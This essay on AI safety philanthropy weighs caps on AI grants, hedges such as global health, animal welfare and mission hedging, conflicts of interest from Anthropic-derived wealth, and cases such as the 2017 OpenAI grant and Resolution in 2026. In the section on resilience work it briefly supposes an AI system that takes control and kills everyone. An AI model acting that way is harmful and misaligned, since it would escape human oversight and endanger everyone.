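When a donor moves half the money from AI to global health, nearly all the protection comes from giving less to AI. The move improves the harmful case from −8 to −3.5, a gain of 4.5 units. Leaving that half in the bank would gain 4 units, so the health grant adds only 0.5.

The true hedge improves the harmful case to −1. This mix also has a higher average than the mix with global health, but only because the hedge is worth 1.8 units on its own and the health grant is worth 1. A weaker hedge that did 4 units of good or 1 unit of harm would have the same average value as the health grant and would still improve the harmful case to −2.

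The donor could put up to 43% of the budget into AI with the stronger hedge, and up to 11% with global health, before a failed AI grant made their giving harmful overall. A donor who only maximises expected value has no reason to use either hedge, because putting everything into AI still gives the highest average.

### Grants that might work as a hedge

Campaigns to slow AI development look like the most direct hedge. If earlier grants sped up AI, a campaign for binding limits works against that harm. If AI turns out to be safe, the campaign may delay useful technology, which is the small loss shown in the table.

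But the campaign is a hedge only if AI grants are more likely to backfire when AI is dangerous. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI is dangerous, and the campaign does 6 units of good if it is and 1 unit of harm if it isn't. If AI grants are just as likely to backfire either way, the campaign does 1.8 units of good on average whether or not the donor's AI grant does harm. The harmful case then averages −3.1, little better than with global health. The campaign may also be weakest when the donor most needs it, because companies that have grown faster can spend more on lobbying.

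Independent oversight becomes more valuable if a lab that donors once supported turns out to be reckless. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Smith. Alexander Berger told him that this kind of oversight "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". But an overseer may be unable to make a company fix the problems it finds, and it usually needs the company's cooperation to find them. Donors who misjudged a lab may also misjudge the organisation they fund to oversee it.

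Resilience work, such as stockpiling vaccines or securing computer networks, limits the damage from a disaster whoever caused it. It would help if someone used AI to start a pandemic or shut down a power grid. It would also help in many disasters unrelated to AI, so it is less likely than a campaign to be wasted if AI goes well. But it can do little against an AI system that takes control and kills everyone, which is the outcome many AI safety donors fear most.

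AI safety giving usually includes independent oversight and campaigns to slow AI, so a cap on it would restrict them too. The cap would shift money towards malaria prevention, which offsets almost none of the harm from AI grants that backfire, and away from some of the few grants that might offset much of it.

### What a catastrophe would do to other grants

Global health grants could also be worth less in the worst case. Suppose a malaria net saves a young child, who would then live another 60 years unless AI killed everyone. If that happened after ten years, the net would have added only ten years of life. The health grant in the example would then be worth about 0.17 units instead of 1, and the harmful case would be −3.9. Campaigns for farm animals have the same weakness. A ban on cages helps hens only as long as people keep them, so a catastrophe that ended farming would also end the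 benefits.

Malaria prevention loses value in an AI catastrophe, which is when a hedge should gain value, but that loss occurs only if the catastrophe happens. An AI grant that raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points has done serious harm, yet a child protected by a bednet will almost certainly live just as long as without the grant. Even with a 10% chance that everyone dies in ten years, the net keeps about 92% of its expected value. A donor who also funds malaria prevention can therefore expect to do a lot of good in the futures where AI doesn't cause a catastrophe. That is a good reason to fund it, though it does nothing for the people whom the AI grant put at risk.

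Spreading money across causes also protects a donor's record, because a foundation whose AI grants come to look foolish can still point to the lives its other grants saved. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, a grantmaker in global health, to $1 billion in July 2026. But a scandal in one area can also hurt people working in others. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fraud damaged the reputation of effective altruism as a whole, including people who worked on malaria or animal welfare.

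### Global health has a sign problem too

So far the health grant has been assumed always to do good. Some people who care about animals doubt this, because people who live longer or become richer eat more meat, fish and eggs. Much of that food comes from factory farms, so saving a person's life may add more suffering for animals than happiness for the person. The EA Forum's *Meat-eater problem* traces the argument to a 2009 online post, and the philosopher Michael Plant examined it in a 2022 journal article.

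The largest estimates come from *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*. It compares the happiness of an average person in 2022 with the suffering that person caused to poultry, farmed fish and other aquatic animals. The suffering was 2.31 times as large as the happiness in Nigeria, 5.17 times in India, 15.5 times worldwide and 34.6 times in China. The essay predicts that the problem in these countries will get worse in the near term as incomes rise.

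If the figure for Nigeria is right, a grant that gives people there 1 unit of happiness also causes 2.31 units of suffering, for a net result of −1.31. If half the budget goes to that grant, the result in the example's harmful case becomes about −4.7, and the donor would do better to leave that half unspent.

These figures depend on how much a chicken or a fish can suffer compared with a person, which nobody knows. If the essay overstates animal suffering by a factor of three, saving lives in Nigeria does net good again, but saving lives in India and China still does net harm. Another estimate, which EA Forum warns readers not to take literally, is that an extra $1,000 a year for a fairly poor person causes between 1 and 190 days of animal suffering. That range is too wide to show whether the extra income does net good.

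There are other reasons for doubt. A child saved today may live for 60 years, and farm animals' lives could improve greatly in that time. People also affect wild animals, for example by clearing forests, and it is very hard to tell whether this increases or reduces their suffering. The essay's author does not take the numbers at face value and isn't confident that saving lives is harmful overall.

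Some critics reject the whole approach, finding it repugnant to let a child get malaria because the child might grow up to eat chicken. A participant in the discussion of *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants* answered that most people already think it is acceptable not to give to global health, for instance because they would rather spend the money on their own children. On this view, the argument is a problem for anyone who gives to global health, thinks animal suffering can outweigh large benefits to people, and thinks donors shouldn't make grants that do net harm.

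A donor who wants to limit AI grants because they may do net harm already accepts the last of those conditions. If the donor also cares a lot about animals, they can't treat malaria prevention as the safe alternative. They could hedge their health grants with animal welfare grants, because campaigns for hens do the most good if animal suffering matters a great deal, which is also when saving human lives is most likely to do harm. Together, the two causes may protect a donor against mistakes about animals, but neither protects much against mistakes about AI.

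### Mission hedging

A donor can also try to hedge through investments. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down*, Roth Tran (2019) proposed that a foundation might buy more shares in the companies it opposes, a strategy she called mission hedging. If those companies prosper when the problem gets worse, the foundation has more money when it needs it most.

*A generalized strategy of mission hedging* illustrates this with a foundation that has $1 million and wants to prevent climate change. The paper compares ordinary diversified investments with fossil fuel shares, treats mild and severe warming as equally likely, and measures the good done in years of healthy life.

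| | Mild warming | Severe warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from diversified investments | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit from fossil fuel shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Good done per $1,000 spent | 10 | 100 | – |
| Total good from diversified investments | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| Total good from fossil fuel shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |

The fossil fuel shares earn 30% less on average but do 11% more good, because more of the money arrives when each dollar does more good. This assumes that a dollar does ten times as much good under severe warming. If it did only four times as much, with the same profits, the strategy would break even, and below that the foundation should diversify.

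The strategy also assumes that buying the shares doesn't help the company. This is roughly true of a large listed company, because another investor would have bought the same shares. The essay warns that it isn't true of early funding for a start-up, which may pay for harmful work that would not otherwise happen. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic's first funding round was of this kind, so it was a poor hedge, whatever its other merits.

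Roth Tran recommends mission hedging only for foundations with a mission to fight a particular activity. She told the American Economic Association (2019) that it is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A foundation that might change causes has less reason to give up financial returns for any one cause.

For AI, the essay suggests buying shares in technology companies and giving the profits to groups that work on AI risk. According to the essay, this could work if AI advances gradually. If AI advances suddenly, there may be no time to sell the shares and spend the money, and after a catastrophe the shares would be worthless. Even before a catastrophe, the problem could become too advanced for donations to help, so the shares would keep rising while each dollar did less good.

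Readers also objected that an AI accident could lower share prices just as it revealed the danger. The author replied that accidents involving self-driving cars had not shaken investors' confidence, and that donors should hold shares in several companies. But diversifying would not help much if an accident led to strict regulation of the whole industry.

The most detailed criticism is a 2022 essay, *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, an earlier work by the same author, starts from the result that donors should put at least some money into mission hedging if their work becomes more cost-effective as the world gets worse, and gives a model for calculating how much. When the author applied the model to AI, ordinary investing usually looked better.

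This is largely because AI shares may not track AI progress closely. Across industries, the correlation between a sector's revenue growth and its share returns averaged only about 0.2. Shares in chip companies had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, compared with 0.15 for the American stock market as a whole. The author thought even a carefully chosen set of shares would probably not exceed 0.5. AI progress would explain about 4% of the variation in returns at a correlation of 0.2, and 25% at 0.5.

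The author also compared donors with a bakery that makes a 10% profit. If wheat is its only cost, a price rise of about 5% wipes out about half the profit, so the bakery has a strong reason to hedge against rising wheat prices. But if AI risk gets 5% worse, a dollar spent on safety becomes only slightly more valuable. Donors could instead borrow money to buy more of a diversified portfolio, which the author expected to earn more for the same risk. In a version of the model that calculates the chance of solving alignment before transformative AI arrives, no reasonable assumptions favoured mission hedging.

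The author was only 70% confident that AI safety donors shouldn't shift more money into mission hedging. The benchmark data ended in 2019, and some of the correlations changed a lot depending on the years chosen. At the time, investors couldn't buy shares on the stock market in a company like Anthropic, whose value depends much more directly on AI progress than a typical chip maker's does.

### Safety budgets that depend on AI shares

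Many donors to AI safety now have something like a mission hedge without having chosen one, because their money comes from AI companies. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. The estimate includes the company's Public Benefit Fund, shares pledged by employees, and the shares Anthropic adds to match those pledges. At the flotation price of $83, the total is about $136 billion.

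The shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). By the same calculation, the commitments had lost more than $21 billion in value in less than a week, over ten times what Coefficient Giving was on track to give away in all of 2026.

The fund could grow faster than the share price. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to it for each 50% rise in value. If the price rose from $83 to $124.50, the fund's stake could rise from 5% to 7%, and its value from about $70 billion to $148 billion. If some of this money goes to AI safety, the field will have much more to spend when Anthropic is doing well, which may well be when AI is advancing fastest.

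The money may not arrive in time, though. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but that pledge isn't included in the $156 billion and isn't legally binding. If AI advanced suddenly in the meantime, these donors would be much richer on paper but couldn't spend most of the money.

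Anthropic's share price can also fall when the danger from AI is growing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* mentions competition from cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. If such models became as capable as Anthropic's, AI would be harder to control, and Anthropic would probably be worth less. Higher interest rates could also lower the share price without making AI safer.

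Even when the hedge works, too many donors may hold it. Mission hedging assumes that an extra dollar does more good when the problem gets worse. But if AI shares rise sharply, safety groups may receive so much money from AI employees that one more donor makes little difference, whereas a crash could leave those groups desperate for funds even though much of the risk remains. A donor whose wealth doesn't come from AI might therefore do more good by avoiding AI shares and keeping money ready for a crash.

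Funding several causes does not solve this problem, because charities in many of them are hoping for the same money. Coefficient Giving increased its commitment to GiveWell partly because it expected far more funding for such work. Fortune (2026) describes a $2.3 million campaign for FarmKind, which raises money for farm animals. The campaign's organisers also held dinners at AI companies to discuss factory farming. If AI shares fell sharply, charities for people and animals could lose money along with AI safety groups. A slowdown in AI might reduce the need for safety work, but just as many children would need malaria nets. A funder that supports both AI safety and health therefore has good reason to sell the AI shares it has set aside for health, even if it keeps some for AI safety.

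Keeping those shares creates a conflict of interest. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes how this came about. Effective altruists made AI safety a priority, some joined AI companies and became rich, and those people now fund organisations that assess the companies.

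The conflict is most serious when safety work succeeds in slowing AI down. If a new law halved Anthropic's share price from $83, its charitable commitments would shrink by about $68 billion. A group that campaigned for the law might lose much of its future funding. The group's staff could still decide that the law was worth it, but they would have a strong financial reason to ask for a weaker one.

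If a funder sold its Anthropic shares, it would no longer have a conflict of interest, but it would also give up the extra money they would bring in if AI sped up. It could instead swap them for shares in a mixture of AI and chip companies, which would give it less reason to favour Anthropic over its competitors. It would still lose money if governments slowed the whole industry down.

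## A cap compared with other safeguards

A donor who fears that AI grants may do harm can cap the total or adopt rules aimed at particular grants. The table compares a cap with four such rules.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Good it forgoes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on AI's share of giving | Any AI grant that would take the total over the limit | Good AI grants that are large or come late in the year | Harmful grants still pass if there is room for them |
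| Ban on grants to frontier labs and on owning their shares | Direct funding for companies that build advanced AI | Board seats, safety work inside labs, investment profits | Staff and ideas still reach labs, and a grantee may become a lab |
| Harm review of each grant | Grants whose likely harm outweighs their benefit | Time, and good grants that a reviewer wrongly rejects | Reviewers overlook indirect effects or want the grant to go ahead |
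| Staged payments with exit terms | Later payments to a grantee that has begun to do harm | Security for the grantee, which makes hiring easier | The harm comes early, or the grantee no longer needs the money |
| Moving money within AI | Work most likely to speed AI up | Useful research that companies might also exploit | The funder misjudges the risk, or safer groups can't use the money |

Of these safeguards, only the cap applies regardless of what a grant is for. This makes it easy to enforce, which may appeal to funders who don't trust their own judgement, but it also means the cap stops good grants as well as bad ones.

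### OpenAI in 2017

In a talk transcribed by GiveWell (2017), Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy had recommended over $100 million in grants in 2016, excluding gifts to the charities GiveWell recommends. Each $10 million payment to OpenAI was therefore less than a tenth of the previous year's total, although the whole grant was nearly a third of it.

Giving was higher in 2017. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky (2018) reported about $40 million for AI, including the $30 million for OpenAI. Adding his figures for criminal justice, farm animals, pandemics, science and smaller areas brings the total to about $142 million. About $90 million more went to GiveWell's recommendations. AI's share depends on whether the donor includes that $90 million and whether it counts the OpenAI grant in full or one payment at a time.

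| How the donor counts | AI giving | Total giving | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole OpenAI grant, without GiveWell | $40 million | $142 million | 28% |
| Whole OpenAI grant, with GiveWell | $40 million | $232 million | 17% |
| One year's payment, without GiveWell | $20 million | $122 million | 16% |
| One year's payment, with GiveWell | $20 million | $212 million | 9% |

A 20% cap would have affected the grant only under the first way of counting. It would still have allowed $28 million for AI that year, leaving about $18 million for OpenAI after the other AI grants. Leaving nothing for OpenAI would have required a cap of about 7%. If OpenAI had accepted $18 million for the same board seat, the 20% cap would have cut the grant by 40%, but Open Philanthropy would still have endorsed OpenAI and perhaps helped it recruit.

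A ban on funding frontier labs would have stopped the whole grant. Open Philanthropy could hardly have claimed an exception, since it thought OpenAI was one of the two organisations most likely to build transformative AI. If the ban had also covered investments by Open Philanthropy's funders, it would have stopped Moskovitz from investing in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy would have gone without the board seat, and there is little public evidence of what that seat achieved.

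Open Philanthropy already had something like a harm review. Karnofsky said in the same talk, three months after the grant became public, that staff had to write down how a grant might go wrong. But he and Cari Tuna gave final approval, and in this case he was also going to join the grantee's board. A reviewer with no part in the deal might have pushed harder, though not necessarily for a refusal. By the earlier estimate, the grant did net harm only if it brought advanced AI forward by more than about three days, and nobody in 2017 could have known whether it would. The reviewer could more easily have asked that Open Philanthropy get the right to choose Karnofsky's successor on the board, so that its influence didn't depend on his being able to stay.

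Open Philanthropy paid the grant in three instalments, so it could have made the later ones conditional. Suppose, as in one of the earlier estimates, that OpenAI could have replaced 60% of each of the first two payments and all of the third. The grant would then have given OpenAI an extra $4 million in each of the first two years and nothing in the third. Stopping after one payment would have halved the grant's effect, but stopping after two would have changed nothing. OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, so an exit term triggered by that would have come too late.

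Moving the money to safer AI work would have been hard because the field was small. Open Philanthropy's three technical safety grants that year totalled $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy would probably have had to save most of the OpenAI money or spend it on another cause.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017

One of those three grants was $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research organisation. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 because it doubted the value of MIRI's approach and feared that a larger grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. An outside machine learning researcher then gave Open Philanthropy a very positive review of some of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical overall because of its advisers' views, but it now thought the research had a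 real chance of being extremely valuable.

The new grant was less than 3% of the year's $142 million, so a cap would have affected it only if larger grants had used up the limit, which could easily have happened. Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant in March, and a 25% cap on full commitments would have left about $5.5 million for all its other AI grants, which actually came to about $10 million. A funder near its cap drops the grants it thinks weakest, and Open Philanthropy had expressed much stronger reservations about MIRI than about OpenAI. The cap might therefore have cut funding for MIRI, a small research group, without affecting the OpenAI grant, which critics regret most.

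A ban on funding labs would have allowed the MIRI grant, and a harm review probably would have too, because MIRI's theoretical research was unlikely to help a company build better models. But the best-known way MIRI sped up AI development was the conference through which DeepMind's founders met their first major investor. A reviewer who looked only at the research would have missed that kind of risk, so a harm review should also cover a grantee's events and publicity.

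The small first grant worked much like a staged payment, although the outside reviewer assessed the research's quality rather than its potential for harm. Open Philanthropy also aimed to provide only about half of MIRI's budget. Limiting its share makes a threat to withdraw more credible, because a funder may be reluctant to stop funding a grantee that would then have to close.

On these figures, MIRI's budget was about $2.5 million a year, so $30 million would have covered it for 12 years. Groups like MIRI might have gained if Open Philanthropy had moved money away from OpenAI, but MIRI could have used only a small part of the money.

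### Resolution in 2026

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 and led by Geoffrey Irving, whose move to DeepMind helped start DeepMind's work on large language models. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported the grant in July. Resolution will receive $108 million, and up to $52 million more depending on its hiring and its need for computing power, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It plans to use AI to speed up theoretical and experimental alignment research, which it hopes will either increase confidence that AI systems are aligned or show why alignment is hard.

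The full grant is about 16% of what Coefficient Giving gave to all causes in 2025, but only about 7% of its likely giving in 2026. The same grant could therefore exceed a cap in one year and fall well below it in the next, with no change in the risk of speeding up AI.

Resolution says it will do no large training runs, so a ban on funding frontier labs would allow the grant. Some of the money may still reach labs, because Resolution plans to pay for AI systems to do part of its reasoning. If a quarter of the grant, or $40 million, went to Anthropic, that would be about 0.03% of what Anthropic had raised by 2026. The research itself is a bigger concern because, as Ngo warned, an AI system that is good at alignment research is likely to be good at capabilities research too.

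Someone reviewing the grant for possible harm would need to find out who could use Resolution's methods, what it would publish, and what it would do with a discovery that made AI more capable. They would also have to consider how its hiring could affect AI labs. Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms, though it won't match the shares that labs offer. Hiring people who build more capable models might slow a lab slightly, but hiring from its safety team could make the lab less careful. Resolution's announcement doesn't discuss these risks. Coefficient Giving may have examined them privately in the six weeks between the first conversation and confirming the grant.

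The conditions on the last $52 million protect against waste, since Resolution gets the money only if it can use it. They offer little protection against harm, because an organisation whose research was speeding up AI might still meet them by hiring quickly and needing more computing power. Better exit terms would let Coefficient Giving stop paying if Resolution began training frontier models or broke an agreed publication policy. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, so it could enforce these terms more easily than Open Philanthropy could have at OpenAI in 2019. But withdrawing its funding might force Resolution to close.

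Coefficient Giving could also reduce the risk by paying for more theory and less automation. That would give up much of the expected benefit if Resolution is right that alignment research must move faster to keep up with the labs. Part of the grant is for Resolution to give to other researchers, so any limits would have to cover those grants too.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money now

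Coefficient Giving is not holding AI to a small share. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

Coefficient Giving gave more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, up by more than half from the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). AI's share was therefore roughly a quarter in 2024 and a third in 2025. For 2026, Coefficient Giving has also promised $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, and by September it had given more than $150 million to biosecurity. AI would receive about 47% of the combined funding for AI, GiveWell's recommendations and biosecurity, so its share of all giving is probably a little under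 half.

If those three sums were the whole budget, a 20% cap would allow about $430 million for AI and block at least $570 million. Yet $430 million is more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025. A percentage cap doesn't limit the amount of harm when the budget is growing so fast. Coefficient Giving planned only $175 million in GiveWell funding for 2026 until July, when its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced the increase. A 20% cap allows one dollar for AI for every four spent elsewhere, so the extra $825 million would have made room for another $206 million in AI grants without making any of them safer.

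According to the CEO's letter, Coefficient Giving tries to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them. If the next dollar would do more good in one fund than in another, it moves money there until the difference disappears. But some choices between worldviews are still zero-sum, according to the letter. In an older account, Open Philanthropy imagined the worldviews as people making deals over money, and admitted that dividing the budget would take many deep judgement calls.

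Outsiders can check part of this method for global health. Coefficient Giving now expects a health grant to save a year of healthy life for about $100. Its 2026 statements give no comparable figure for AI, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the last dollar spent on AI does as much good as the last one spent on health.

Staff time limits AI's share of funding more than any rule does. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on further growth. Its CEO warned in a March letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but by September it was on course to nearly triple. A cap based on the March forecast would have been out of date within six months.

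Neither the letter nor the September statement sets out a policy on AI grants that might do harm, though Coefficient Giving may have one internally. The letter says that Coefficient Giving supports AI work that "seems robustly good across many different futures" and wants shorter investigations for lower-risk grants. Both suggest that it considers possible harm, but neither is a rule for when to refuse a grant. Coefficient Giving has known about the problem for years. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warned that people trying to do good in this field could easily do harm. Its example was that publicity about AI risk could lead to inaccurate news coverage and premature regulation, which is almost the opposite of the worry about speeding AI up.

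Coefficient Giving has also sped up its approvals. A typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an AI safety institute. Quick decisions can be good, especially if AI is advancing fast and organisations need time to hire. But with fewer people checking each grant, it matters more that at least one of them has the job of looking for harm.

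### When other donors can fill the gap

A cap adopted by one funder reduces total spending on AI safety only if other donors don't replace the money. The research group FAR.AI, for example, obtained over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from funders that included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If one of them had reached a cap, the others might have given more, but a new group like Resolution, which had only one funder, would have found it harder to replace the money.

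Other donors may also prefer different work. The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, predicted in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that groups such as MIRI and PauseAI would receive little of the money from Anthropic shares. Donors who work at AI companies may not want to pay for campaigns to stop those companies.

Suppose a cap removes $60 million from research that companies favor and $40 million from campaigns for binding limits. If other donors replace 90% of the research money but only 10% of the campaign money, research loses $6 million and campaigns lose $36 million. Most of the loss would then fall on the work least likely to speed up AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. If she is right, the cap would take less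 from such campaigns, because they already receive little from Coefficient Giving.

Money that a cap redirects to global health could also displace other donors there. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations will make further donations to those charities less cost-effective, and that some donors may give elsewhere. If any gave to AI safety instead, they would partly undo the cap.

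Other donors can also replace money that a ban or a harm review withholds. But a funder that rejects a grant as harmful can explain why, and its reasons may persuade other donors not to fund it. Those donors learn nothing about the grant if the funder rejects it because of a cap.

### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 may bring in many more donors. The founders' pledge of 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion at the flotation price, according to KSL. Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund, its employees' pledges and the shares Anthropic adds to match those pledges are worth about $136 billion at the same price, for a total of about $248 billion. Coefficient Giving and its predecessor have directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

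Much of this money may come late or never. Lock-ups on employees' and founders' shares will delay much of it until spring 2027 or later. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have given away their whole fortunes. The pledge could also lose value. Transformer estimated the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion in early 2026. Its value roughly tripled within a year and could fall just as quickly. If Anthropic's valuation dropped to $1 trillion, the pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

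Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes future funding for global health as the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that donors give away soon, and the share of those donations that goes to the cause. The same calculation works for AI safety. If the founders' pledged stock keeps its value and they give away 5% of it a year, with 30% of that going to AI safety, the field gets about $1.7 billion a year. If the stock loses half its value and they give away 2% a year, with 10% of that going to AI safety, the field gets about $110 million a year. The first figure is well above Coefficient Giving's expected AI spending in 2026, and the second is about a ninth of it.

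In the first case, a cap at Coefficient Giving would do little to limit total spending on AI safety. New donors could fund the projects Coefficient Giving turned down, and some might be less careful about harm. In the second case, a cap would have a much larger effect, but it would restrict funding for a field that had already expanded in the hope of money that did not arrive.

Careful screening becomes more urgent if the money does arrive. Coefficient Giving says it is funding groups now partly to prepare them to use future donations well, and Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several donors once it has shown results. Coefficient Giving's choice of grantees may therefore affect where billions of dollars go later. If it helps build an organisation that speeds up AI, other donors' money may fund much of the harm.

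Screening also has drawbacks, since it delays grants and can reject good ones. Suppose a funder makes 100 equal AI grants, of which 95 each do 1 unit of good and five each do 3 units of harm, for a net good of 80 units. A review that stops two of the harmful grants but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones raises the net good only to about 81, and that gain may not justify the delay. If each harmful grant does 10 units of harm instead, the same review raises the net good from 45 to about 60.

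A cap that removed 40 of the 100 grants at random would also stop two harmful ones on average, along with 38 good ones. If each bad grant did 10 units of harm, the total would fall to 27 units, plus whatever good the money did elsewhere. The cap would match the review only if the freed money did as much good in other causes as the successful AI grants do. A funder with opportunities that good should move its money out of AI anyway, because the average AI grant in this example is worth only 0.45 units.

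### Questions for a grantmaker

1. **Does the grantee build frontier models, or could it start to?** A ban would rule out the first kind of grantee. For the second, the grant agreement can end the funding if the grantee begins training such models. The ban should also cover shares that the funder or its decision-makers own in these companies.
2. **How could the grant speed up AI, and who has checked?** The harm review should cover research, staff, publicity and reputation. The reviewer should not be someone who proposed the grant or who would gain a board seat or a job from it.
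3. **Could another AI project do most of the same good with less risk?** If so, and if it can use the money, the funder should move the money there. In 2017 there were few such projects, but there are many more now.
4. **What would make the funder stop paying, and how much would it still hold by then?** Staged payments help only if signs of harm appear before most of the money has gone. The exit terms should name those signs, and the grantee should still need the money when they appear.
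5. **How many of the funder's other AI grants depend on the same belief?** If a large share of them would backfire together, for example because safety work at labs turns out to speed up AI, a cap on that group of grants makes more sense than a cap on AI as a whole.
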